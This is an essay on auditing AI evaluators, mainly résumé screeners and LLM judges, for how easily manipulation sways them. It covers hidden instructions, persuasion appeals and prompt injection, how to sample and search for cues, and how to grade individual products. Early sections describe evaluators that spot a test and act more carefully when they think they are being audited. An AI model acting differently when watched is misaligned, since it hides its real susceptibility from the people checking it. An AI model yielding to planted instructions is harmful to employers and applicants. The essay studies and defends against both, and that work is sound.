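### Noticing the manipulation or noticing the test

In a bias audit, the evaluator has no reason to remark on a name, and any suspicion interferes with the test. A manipulation audit differs because a good evaluator should notice the manipulation, such as an instruction hidden in an essay. But if the evaluator concludes that an auditor planted the instruction, and becomes more careful for that reason, the audit no longer shows how it would treat a real cheat.

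The manipulation itself can reveal the test. An evaluator may have seen such text in training mainly as an example from security research, and so treat it as a sign of a test. An audit can't remove this clue without also removing the manipulation it is meant to study.

The possible error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $r$ be the share of submissions that the evaluator recognises as a test, $\tau_R$ the manipulation effect on those submissions and $\tau_U$ the effect on the rest. If recognition is unrelated to how susceptible the evaluator would otherwise be, the audit measures

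$$\tau = r\,\tau_R + (1-r)\,\tau_U$$

Suppose the audit finds an effect of three points, and the evaluator resists completely whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of the submissions, the effect on the others is 3.06 points. If it recognises 70%, the effect on the others is ten points. Vohra and Ravikiran obtained both of these recognition rates for the same kind of disguised bundle, by asking in different ways.

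Discarding the submissions that the evaluator recognised as tests would make the audit exaggerate susceptibility to manipulation. Noticing a manipulation gives the evaluator a reason to suspect a test, so the manipulated versions left in the sample would disproportionately be those in which it had missed the manipulation. The remaining manipulated and placebo versions would also no longer match, because the auditor would have discarded different items from each group.

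### Designs that could separate the two

The auditor can start by removing clues unrelated to the manipulation, and using real documents helps. Lukk decided against real appeals because they vary in length, complexity and urgency, and rewriting them to match would reintroduce the researcher's influence. This is less of a problem in a manipulation audit, because both versions can come from one real document. The manipulations can be realistic too, since Zhang and colleagues found examples in real résumés.

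The auditor should also mix the manipulated versions with ordinary submissions, so that manipulations appear at roughly the rate the organisation might expect. This matters most for a system that reads submissions in batches or remembers earlier ones, because a sudden run of hidden instructions would look strange. A model that starts every session afresh cannot detect how often manipulations occur, but it can still detect an implausible document or an unusual prompt.

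These precautions make recognition less likely, but they don't measure its effect. To measure it, the auditor can vary the signs of a test separately from the manipulation. Half of the pairs go through the organisation's normal process, and half come with a note that they are part of a test. The table gives an invented example.

| | Pass rate with placebo | Pass rate with manipulation | Manipulation effect |
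|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal process** | 32% | 38% | 6 points |
| **Announced as a test** | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

The announcement lowers the placebo pass rate by two points, so the evaluator is a little stricter with everyone. It also cuts the manipulation effect from six points to one, so an audit that the evaluator recognised could miss most of the evaluator's susceptibility to manipulation. If the effect were six points in both settings, it would probably matter little whether the evaluator recognised the test. The design needs a large sample because it compares two effects.

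A model might respond to being told that it is being tested but not to suspecting it, or the reverse. Garg and colleagues cite research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. The normal process may also contain clues that make the evaluator suspect a test. It could then be suspicious in both settings, and the comparison would understate the difference.

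### Asking the evaluator what it noticed

Asking the evaluator directly, in a separate session, takes less work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In a manipulation audit, the auditor needs to ask, in different sessions, whether anything in the submission was meant to influence the verdict and what the request was for. The auditor also needs to ask both questions about the placebo versions, to measure how often the evaluator raises a false alarm.

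Suppose an evaluator points out the manipulation in 80% of manipulated versions, and calls 5% of the manipulated versions and 5% of the placebo versions a test. It can evidently detect manipulation, and the manipulation isn't what reveals the audit. If it instead calls 60% of the manipulated versions and 5% of the placebo versions a test, the manipulation is probably revealing the audit, and the auditor should be wary of treating good performance as evidence of how the evaluator behaves in real use.

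The wording of the question alone can produce false alarms. When the list of options included a fairness test, Vohra and Ravikiran's models chose it for 74% of the placebo bundles, which contained no demographic contrast. Open questions avoid suggesting the answer but may miss suspicions that a model doesn't volunteer. The replies also have to be interpreted, and Vohra and Ravikiran did this with a keyword rule that nobody had independently checked. They treat the open question as a lower limit on recognition and the multiple-choice question as an upper limit. For disguised bundles, these limits were 2% and 70%, a range too wide to show much about how often the models recognised the test.

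In the new session, the model rereads the request with a question that invites suspicion. Its answer to either question therefore shows what it can detect when prompted, which may differ from what it detected while judging.

The evaluator's reasoning at the time of the verdict doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the test. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. Gupta and colleagues searched one judge's reasoning across 4,560 judgments and found no mention of the consequences described in its instructions. But their search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should have turned up by accident in discussions of harmful content, so a count of zero may mean the search was faulty.

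An auditor who can edit a model's internal workings may not need to rely on its self-reports. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. When they neutralised those patterns, the differences in interview rates fell below 2.5%. An auditor could likewise neutralise a pattern that corresponds to recognising a test, and see whether the manipulation effect grows. The difficulty would be finding a pattern that doesn't also help the model recognise manipulation.

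## Choosing which manipulations to test

An audit measures only how an evaluator responds to the manipulations the auditor chose, even if the evaluator never recognises the test. In a bias audit this choice is fairly safe. Gaebler and colleagues took their names from a voter file, so the names were in use before the audit, and an applicant who is denied an interview because of his name will have the same name on his next application. But a manipulator picks a cue because it might work, and tries another if it fails.

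The analogy between the two kinds of audit is weakest in the choice of cues. Placebos, larger samples and repeated judgments help an auditor measure the effect of a given cue, but they don't show whether the auditor chose the right one. Sampling more names brings an auditor closer to the average effect for the whole group, but manipulation cues have no stable population to sample. People choose them according to what they believe about the evaluator, and a published audit can change those beliefs.

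### Three figures from the same results

An audit of several cues could report the average effect over a fixed set, an average that weights each cue by how often people use it, or the worst effect the auditor found with a stated amount of effort. If $\tau_k$ is the manipulation effect of cue $k$, these are

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\tau_k, \qquad \max_{k \in S}\,\tau_k$$

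where $K$ is the number of cues in the set, $w_k$ is the share of manipulated submissions that use cue $k$, and $S$ is the set of cues that the auditor's search turned up.

Suppose nine cues do nothing and a tenth raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points. The plain average effect is 4 points. If each cue is weighted by the share of manipulators who use it, the average is 0.4 points when 1% use the tenth cue and 24 points when 60% do. The worst effect is 40 points, but an auditor who had time to test only five of the ten cues, picked at random, would miss it half the time.

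The plain average depends heavily on how the auditor draws up the list. Adding ten more useless cues would halve it to 2 points, and adding nine rewordings of the working cue would raise it to 21, though the evaluator would be just as easy to manipulate. The plain average is therefore useful mainly for comparing evaluators on the same list. The weighted average estimates what manipulators gain at present. It can go out of date because people change cues and because, in a ranking, each cue helps less as more candidates manipulate.

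The worst effect matters most to an organisation that expects determined manipulators, but it is hard to estimate. The estimate will be too low if the search misses a stronger cue, and it can be too high because the auditor reports the largest of several noisy estimates. Suppose none of the ten cues works, and the auditor tests each on 800 pairs, of which 9% are discordant. The largest of the ten estimates would still average about 1.6 percentage points. The auditor should therefore retest the cue with the largest estimated effect on new base items.

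### What applicants hide in résumés

An auditor who wants to weight cues by how often people use them needs data on actual use. For résumés, the best evidence is a study by Zhang and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They combined 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025 with 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025, and their detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 for hidden content. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only qualifications, most often lists of skills. The published percentages imply that only about 140 contained instructions, which is a small sample for deciding which instructions to test. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study, describes the hidden text as instructions, so an auditor who relied on that article would test the rarer kind of hidden text.

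In the longer series, the share of résumés with hidden content stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter series, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because more people applied. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés, so the current mix of hidden content may partly reflect what people thought would work on older keyword-matching software.

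The detector looks for text that a reader couldn't see, such as white text on a white page, and then asks a language model whether someone hid it deliberately. The researchers checked it by running a second detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, and by inspecting samples by hand. They estimate that 86.1% of the 2,030 résumés flagged by the main detector contained deliberately hidden content, so about 280 were probably false alarms. They also inspected 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found nothing hidden.

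Zhang and colleagues call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound. Removing the false alarms would lower it to about 0.9%. But finding no missed cases in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. Among the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, that rate would mean about 1,800 missed cases on top of the roughly 720 real cases found, so the true rate in that group could be between just over 1% and about 4%. Companies' figures vary even more. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, told The Independent it had found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés scanned with its new AI system, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1%.

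The study measured attempts at manipulation but not whether they succeeded. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test live screening systems to avoid harming applicants. Their data can therefore supply the weights $w_k$ but not the effects $\tau_k$.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how often web pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems and how often models follow them. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and found about 15,400 such instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when models received the page with its structure intact. An auditor could similarly collect real manipulation attempts from submissions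 to an evaluator, group them into templates, and test each template in proportion to its use.

The auditor would have to decide what counts as one use. One template in the web study appeared 1,463 times but on only two sites, while another appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 sites. The first template gets more weight if the auditor counts appearances, but the second gets about 500 times as much weight as the first if the auditor counts sites. The same problem would arise if one CV-writing service added the same hidden list to hundreds of clients' résumés.

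### Lists built from theory

When researchers lack data on which manipulations people use, they usually draw up a list of kinds to test. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested four kinds of résumé manipulation in each of four positions in the document, and some kinds succeeded more than 80% of the time. This design shows which kinds an evaluator is vulnerable to, but it is a poor guide to current harm because it gives hidden instructions the same weight as hidden keywords, which are far more common.

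Hwang and colleagues based their seven kinds of persuasion on Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to logic, emotion and character. The next table shows the average percentage change in the scores from their four main judges, all now old models, across all six mathematics benchmarks. The averages include cases where the score fell.

| Kind of appeal | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | All four main judges |
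|---|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator's earlier judgments** | +4.9% | +1.7% | +3.2% |
| **Fairness in return for effort** | +2.6% | +1.6% | +2.2% |
| **The evaluator's role and values** | +4.6% | 0.0% | +1.8% |
| **Expert approval** | +4.6% | −1.0% | +1.5% |
| **Flattery** | +0.5% | −1.1% | +0.4% |
| **Majority opinion** | +0.6% | −4.5% | −0.7% |
| **Pity** | −1.2% | −1.8% | −1.0% |
| **Average of the seven** | +2.4% | −0.7% | +1.1% |

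For GPT-4o, the choice of measure decides whether persuasion appears to help or hurt the submitter. An auditor who reported only the plain average would conclude that persuasion backfires, but a submitter who picked the best kind of persuasion would gain 1.7%. That gain is only about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the study had no placebo.

A list of single appeals also leaves out combinations, which can raise scores more. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best pair raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, while the best single appeal raised them by 1.6% to 3.4%. Seven kinds of appeal make 21 pairs, so testing combinations adds many tests.

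A list of manipulations that suits one task may not suit another. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models, also now old, whether 2,000 computer programs, half of them wrong, were correct. They tested six kinds of change that didn't affect what the programs did. A comment declaring the code correct made verdicts more favourable than any other change. It raised the share of wrong Python programs accepted from 36.9% to 49.0% for GPT-4o and from 16.5% to 41.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. A comment crediting an expert raised GPT-4o's figure by only 2.3 points and left Llama's unchanged, though expert approval had been one of the strongest appeals to GPT-3.5 in mathematics.

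Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, making GPT-4o reject far more programs, both correct and incorrect. Moon and colleagues summarise each kind of change by the average size of its effect, ignoring its direction. This makes sense in a study of accuracy, but a manipulation audit needs to keep the direction, because submitters won't choose a cue that hurts them. For GPT-4o and incorrect Python programs, the six effects average 8.9 points if direction is ignored and −1.6 points if it is kept, while the cue that helps submitters most gains them 12.1 points.

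The amount of a cue can matter as well as its kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate for wrong Python programs rose from 36.5% to 43.2% with one unused function added, and to 53.4% with eight.

Each of these studies supports a different sampling frame, the list from which an auditor draws cues. The résumé data support a frame that weights cues by how often people use them, but only for hidden text, because the detectors do not detect flattery or false claims in plain view. The persuasion study offers a broad range of appeals that could be added to almost any written work, but it has no data on how often people use them. The code study shows why an auditor should add cues specific to the task.

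### Searching for the worst case

A determined manipulator would adapt to the evaluator instead of working through a list. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how much difference this makes for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Because the final test used separate tasks, luck in choosing the strongest attack can't explain the increase.

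The number of tries matters too. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If every try at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Nearly every try at some of the tasks must therefore have failed, which can't be seen from the average alone.

An auditor who reports the worst effect found in a search should state how many tries the search took, who or what conducted it, and what feedback they received. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, but participants manipulated every model at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding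 at least once within about 139 tries against the most resistant model and eight against the least resistant. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so the number of tries needed would vary widely between attackers. Participants also saw how the model responded, whereas a job applicant usually gets one try per vacancy and no score. An applicant could, however, practise on a publicly available model.

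In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive search to raise AI judges' scores. Their program had 25 tries to edit a text to suit known style preferences, and it used each score to choose the next edit. It raised scores in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale, and different judges were vulnerable to different edits. But any increase counted as a success, and repeated tries produce some increases by chance. If a judge's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 scores will be about one point above average even if no edit helps. An auditor can control for this by running a placebo search with the same number of neutral edits, then rescoring the highest-scoring text from each search in new sessions.

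A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of resistance. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, reports an automated search that scored zero against most of the systems tested. It does not present this as a sign of robustness, because the search may have failed to get started. A search can also do worse than a fixed list. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded less often than the original ones, because each new attack had to differ from all the originals. The auditor should therefore include the known cues when reporting the worst effect.

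Searching for better wording also doesn't determine which outcomes to look for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) argues that AI systems in general may resist attacks aimed at one outcome without resisting attacks aimed at another. For example, an evaluator that never gives a manipulated essay full marks might still raise it from a fail to a bare pass, which may be all the submitter wants.

### Why a passed audit expires

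Once an auditor publishes the cues, a developer can filter them out or train the evaluator to resist them. The evaluator will then do better on the same audit, even if it is no harder to manipulate in other ways. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested filters on familiar wordings and on paraphrases written as if the manipulator had read the filter. With the filters alone, 16.7% of attacks still worked. The screener was a simulation with fixed rules, so this result is evidence about the filters but not about how a real model would respond.

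Similar gaps appear in tests of real models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The paper used 420 cases to test the fixed attacks and 40 cases, which it describes as vulnerable, to test the adaptive ones, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

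Manipulators can read a published audit and switch to the cues that work. In the example with ten cues, publication could raise the share of manipulators who use the working cue from 1% to 60%, and the weighted average from 0.4 points to 24, without any change to the evaluator. Employers' responses also affect which cues manipulators use. Entrepreneur reports that companies are updating their software to catch hidden text, which gives applicants a reason to make the same claims openly. Auditors should therefore date each audit and repeat it when the cues become public or the evaluator changes.

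### Fixed public sets or adaptive tests

The main argument for a fixed public set is that it allows fair comparisons, because different evaluators, or different versions of one evaluator, face the same cues. Other researchers can also find mistakes in a public set. CAISI's staff, for example, fixed faults in the public test they used and added three kinds of attack it lacked. Results from adaptive searches are harder to compare because they depend on the searcher's skill and persistence.

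A fair comparison on old cues may only show which developer has prepared for them. A fixed attack can also make defences look better than they are. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence added to that model looked excellent.

Adaptive testing covers more of what a manipulator might do, and it can find weaknesses that nobody had listed. Its defenders can answer the complaint about comparability by using the same search method, starting cues and number of tries for every evaluator. But an evaluator could still score well because it happens to resist that search method, as the failed runs in *RAISED* suggest.

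A fixed set is most useful as a minimum standard, because failing it is strong evidence of a problem but passing it is only weak evidence of safety. Passing becomes even weaker evidence as the set gets older. An auditor can slow this decline by publishing the kinds of cue and the procedure but keeping the exact wordings private. Dziemian and colleagues took roughly this approach, releasing their test environment but few of the successful attacks, and they plan to hold new competitions regularly.

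An auditor who can run only one search might run it on the most resistant evaluator and reuse the resulting cues on the others. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. That finding is about agents, though, and Yang and colleagues found that style changes that worked on one judge did not readily transfer to another. Cues found on one AI evaluator are therefore a reasonable place to start a search on another, but a poor replacement for that search.

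## Judging one deployed evaluator

An employer choosing a résumé screener needs to know whether that particular product is easy to manipulate, which an average over many products doesn't show. Bias audits had the same limitation for years. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent most employers only four résumés, which was enough to show that employers discriminated on average but far too few to show which ones did.

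### Finding the employers that discriminate

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters designed an experiment around individual companies. They picked 108 of the largest US employers and sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name.

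They sent 83,643 applications. Employers tried to contact about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details. But the gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for less than 5%.

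The researchers tested each firm separately to decide which ones to flag. At the 5% level, the tests flagged 31 firms for discriminating against Black applicants. The researchers estimated from the number of firms with little sign of discrimination that at most 39% of the 108 firms did not discriminate. Chance alone would lead the tests to flag about two of those firms ($0.05 \times 0.39 \times 108 \approx 2.1$), so the false-discovery rate, the share of flags that are false, would be about 7%. A stricter threshold brought this rate below 5% and left 23 flagged firms, of which about one should be a false alarm.

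The count of 23 firms depends on the method. It comes from a test for discrimination against Black applicants only. A test that also allowed for discrimination against white applicants flagged eight firms. Another way of calculating the significance of each firm's gap flagged 35.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Unlike a flag, the measured gap shows how much a firm discriminates, but only imprecisely. The largest measured gaps are usually due partly to chance. Empirical Bayes methods correct for this by using the results for all the firms to improve the estimate for each one.

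The auditor first measures each firm's gap, $\hat{\Delta}_f$, and its standard error, $s_f$. Next the auditor estimates how much the true gaps vary, by taking the variance of the measured gaps and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Each firm's estimate is then a weighted average of its own measured gap and the average gap for all firms, $\bar{\Delta}$:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_f = w_f\,\hat{\Delta}_f + (1-w_f)\,\bar{\Delta}, \qquad w_f = \frac{\theta}{\theta + s_f^2}$$

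where $\theta$ is the variance of the true gaps. Suppose a firm has a measured gap of six points, the average is 2.1 and the standard deviation of the true gaps is 1.9.

| Standard error of the firm's gap | Weight on the firm's own result | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 0.78 | 5.2 points |
| **2 points** | 0.47 | 4.0 points |
| **4 points** | 0.18 | 2.8 points |

This simple formula works best if the true gaps follow a bell curve. In the experiment, most firms had small gaps and a few had very large ones, so Kline and colleagues also estimated the shape of the distribution and shrank the largest gaps less. The resulting estimates predicted well. Those based on only the first three of the five waves of applications had a correlation of 0.7 with the firms' true gaps in the last two.

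### Turning estimates into grades

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), by the same economists, named the companies and graded 97 of them on the percentage gap between white and Black contact rates. Ranking the companies from 1 to 97 would have produced many wrong comparisons.

Their method treats each pair of firms as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns $\lambda$, ranking it wrongly costs 1, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If $\pi$ is the probability that the first firm discriminates more, ranking it as worse pays off on average only when

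$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.25, so they needed 80% confidence to separate two firms.

The same procedure could grade AI evaluators on their manipulation effects. Suppose evaluators A, B and C have shrunken effects of six, four and two percentage points, each with a standard deviation of two points. The probability that A is more susceptible than C is 92%, which is enough to give them different grades. But the probability is only 76% that A is more susceptible than B, and the same for B and C. Judged separately, each of those two pairs would tie, but no set of grades can include both ties and still grade A below C.

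The auditor therefore compares the expected winnings from each complete set of grades. Giving all three the same grade earns nothing, and giving each a different grade earns 0.05. The best choice is two grades, with B sharing a grade with either A or C, which earns 0.10.

A higher $\lambda$ produces more grades and more mistakes. In a 2023 draft, Kline and colleagues ranked the 76 first names in the experiment by how often employers responded to them. Giving each name its own rank produced an expected correlation of 0.44 with the true order but misordered 28% of pairs. The 80% rule produced two grades, which lowered the correlation to 0.29 and the share of misordered pairs to 7%.

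For the companies, the rule produced three grades, with an expected 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. The average gap was 24% among firms with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. Only two firms received the worst grade, which shows how few confident conclusions the data supported about individual companies, even after up to 1,000 applications to each. When the researchers also used each firm's industry, the rule produced four grades, and nine firms received the worst one. The expected share of misordered pairs rose to 5.6%, but the correlation with the true order rose from 0.21 to 0.46. The drawback is that a firm's grade then depends partly on how its competitors behave.

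### Too few separate evaluators

An auditor with unrestricted access to an AI evaluator needs shrinkage less. In the 800-pair example, the standard error was about one percentage point. If true manipulation effects varied between evaluators with a standard deviation of four points, the evaluator's own result would get 93% of the weight. With only 50 pairs, perhaps because the auditor was submitting them to a live system, that result would get 47%.

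The bigger problem is that many products run on the same evaluator. Kline and colleagues' method assumes that firms' results are independent, which is reasonable for companies with their own recruiters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models assess applicants on how they play online games. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected at one company would be rejected by the same model at another. Different models also rejected the same applicants more often than chance would predict. In the data from the 108 large employers, by contrast, rejections by different firms looked independent.

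Suppose an auditor tests 30 products, six built on each of five models, and the manipulation effects of products that share a model have a correlation of 0.8. By the design-effect formula, the 30 products provide about as much information on the average evaluator as six unrelated products would. That is a weak basis for estimating how much evaluators vary, which both the shrinkage and the grades depend on.

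The auditor could treat model families as Kline and colleagues treated industries, shrinking each product's estimate towards its family's average. Tests by Norman and colleagues give this some support. On a set of hard judging tasks, three Anthropic models had an average agreement score of 0.77 with the correct answers (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while three OpenAI models averaged 0.47. But the Anthropic models themselves ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, so a family average would be a poor substitute for testing the product.

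### Evaluators that change

Kline and colleagues found no clear change in the racial gap over five waves of applications between 2019 and 2021, so a grade based on the whole period made sense. But a vendor can replace an AI evaluator overnight, so a grade based on a long period could combine results from different evaluators.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares how different evaluators judge the same four sets of answers, using four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. Of 18 such steps between neighbouring models, only that one and the same step on another set were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No MiniMax upgrade made a detectable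 difference to accuracy.

An employer should still run a new audit after a minor update, because two releases with the same accuracy could respond differently to a manipulation cue. The study tested one crude cue, a passage of harmless padding. It swayed the smallest Qwen3 model 55% of the time and the MiniMax releases about 13% of the time, so the better judges were less susceptible but not immune.

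### The same CV, ten times

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and a staff member applied to each with the same CV. *Humanless Resources?*, which the group published that July, reports that Talenteria's scores for the legal officer ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. A pass mark of 6 would have rejected two of the ten applications. At that rate, two identical applications would get different verdicts about a third of the time.

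When the testers did set a pass mark of 6, the platform applied it inconsistently. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal officer applications unsorted. An auditor studying only the scores would have missed this second source of inconsistency. Manatal scored more consistently, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28%, but it gave one CV written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78%.

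Privacy International also concludes that both platforms favoured CVs written by AI, even when these contained unfilled placeholders for the degree. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the two CVs were not a matched pair. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the human-written CV as "bare-bones", while ChatGPT was given the full job advertisement. The AI-written CVs could have scored higher because they matched more keywords, were longer or described the candidate's experience more fully. To separate these explanations from a preference for AI writing, the testers would have needed a human-written CV tailored to the same advertisement.

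Talenteria (2026) replied that the results might not reflect its current product because it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, changed its scoring criteria and let recruiters override scores. It also releases a new version about once a month, and some customers connect their own OpenAI account and choose the model. This is a fair objection to treating the findings as current, but it also means that the product's name doesn't identify one evaluator, because two employers could use Talenteria in the same week and get verdicts from different models.

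### Auditing the whole system

The auditor should judge a specific configuration of the evaluator on a specific date. Roy and colleagues argue that readiness for use is a property of the configured system, not of the language model inside it. Their results support this, since the same four models became far harder to manipulate once the researchers changed the permissions and marked off the résumé text.

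Other parts of the system can matter as much. Document-parsing software can turn an invisible list of skills into ordinary text or drop it altogether. Software also has to extract a verdict from the model's reply. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and whenever the software couldn't extract a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points after debate, but the researchers hadn't kept the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate rather than the software.

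The pass mark determines which changes in score affect an applicant, and human reviewers may correct the result or approve it without checking. Employers told the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, that they tended to use automated tools early, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. The average position at pymetrics' clients drew 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as equivalent to a rejection because nobody could read them all. Human review may not help much even when it happens. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people checking them.

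Suppose a manipulation cue raises the automated pass rate by three percentage points, and recruiters later reject half of the extra passes. The manipulation effect on the whole system is then 1.5 points. If the recruiters see only a score and a summary that the manipulation has already distorted, the effect could stay at three points. An audit of the model alone can't distinguish these cases.

### What New York's law requires

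Few laws require anything like this. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates. According to Gaebler and colleagues, an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each race and gender relative to the most favoured group, and the results must be public. The law doesn't require anyone to act on a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

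The law doesn't require matched pairs, which the Texas audit needed to separate bias from differences in qualifications. It also doesn't require any test of manipulation, so a screener that passed every applicant who added a certain sentence could get a perfect result if applicants in every group added it equally often.

Pooled ratios can also hide problems in particular configurations. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual warning level of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data had ratios for Black applicants that were below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

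The legal status of evidence from correspondence audits is also uncertain. Neumark reports that US courts have let organisations that run audits bring claims, but Kline and colleagues describe these organisations' legal standing as unresolved. Kline and colleagues think the evidence is more likely to help a regulator decide whom to investigate than to win a case by itself. They also caution that a bad grade on their report card is not a finding that a company broke the law.

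### Live audits and the people they affect

A live audit deceives employers and takes up their time. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, employers contacted fictitious applicants about 20,000 times. Real applicants can also lose out if a fictitious candidate takes one of a few interview slots. Researchers have usually defended these harms as small for each employer and necessary to expose illegal conduct that employers would not admit.

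That defence is weaker for a manipulation audit, because being easy to manipulate is usually a flaw rather than an offence, and it harms the employer too. Planted instructions might also lead an employer to tighten its filters and reject honest applicants whose résumés contain odd formatting.

Many online services also forbid false accounts, automated submissions or attempts to probe their security. In 2020 a federal court in Washington considered the case of researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites, and reasoned that breaking a site's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the main US computer-misuse law. A site could still ban the auditor or sue for breach of contract. The case concerned false profiles, so an auditor who sends text designed to take control of a model can rely on it less.

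The nearest precedent for a live manipulation audit went badly. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented identities to send a few patches to the maintainers of the Linux operating system. The patches looked like minor fixes but contained flaws, to test whether reviewers would notice them. The researchers said they had taken care to stop flawed code from being merged. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

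The maintainers objected that the study plainly involved human subjects, since people review the patches. Nobody had asked for their consent, the test had wasted overstretched reviewers' time, and a mistake could have put a security flaw into computers around the world. In April 2021, after the same group sent more poor patches from a separate project, a senior maintainer barred contributions from the university. Developers then had to recheck hundreds of its earlier patches, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

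The researchers had a point that an announced test would not have measured how vigilant reviewers normally are. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission and kept the date from individual reviewers, as companies do when they hire people to test their security.

### Consent, copies and realism

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, an auditor of AI evaluators can test a copy of the evaluator. Privacy International did roughly this by signing up for free trials, posting its own vacancies and using its own staff as candidates. It deceived no employer and displaced no applicant. It could also see the scores and set the pass mark, which an ordinary applicant cannot do.

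Using a trial account made the test less realistic. A trial account has no working recruiters or real pool of rival applicants, and its settings may differ from a paying customer's. For example, Talenteria says it trains customers to use its automatic screening questions only for strict requirements such as a work permit, but the testers found no such guidance on the set-up page and used them for open-ended questions.

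An auditor would have a better copy if an employer agreed to duplicate its own parser, instructions, model and pass mark. The auditor could then replay past applications with and without a manipulation cue, if the law allowed this use of the applicants' data. Bommasani and colleagues have shown that replay can work. Pymetrics' models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could calculate how every applicant would have fared for every position. Their agreement with pymetrics barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. But the data ended in 2022, and the study didn't appear until 2026.

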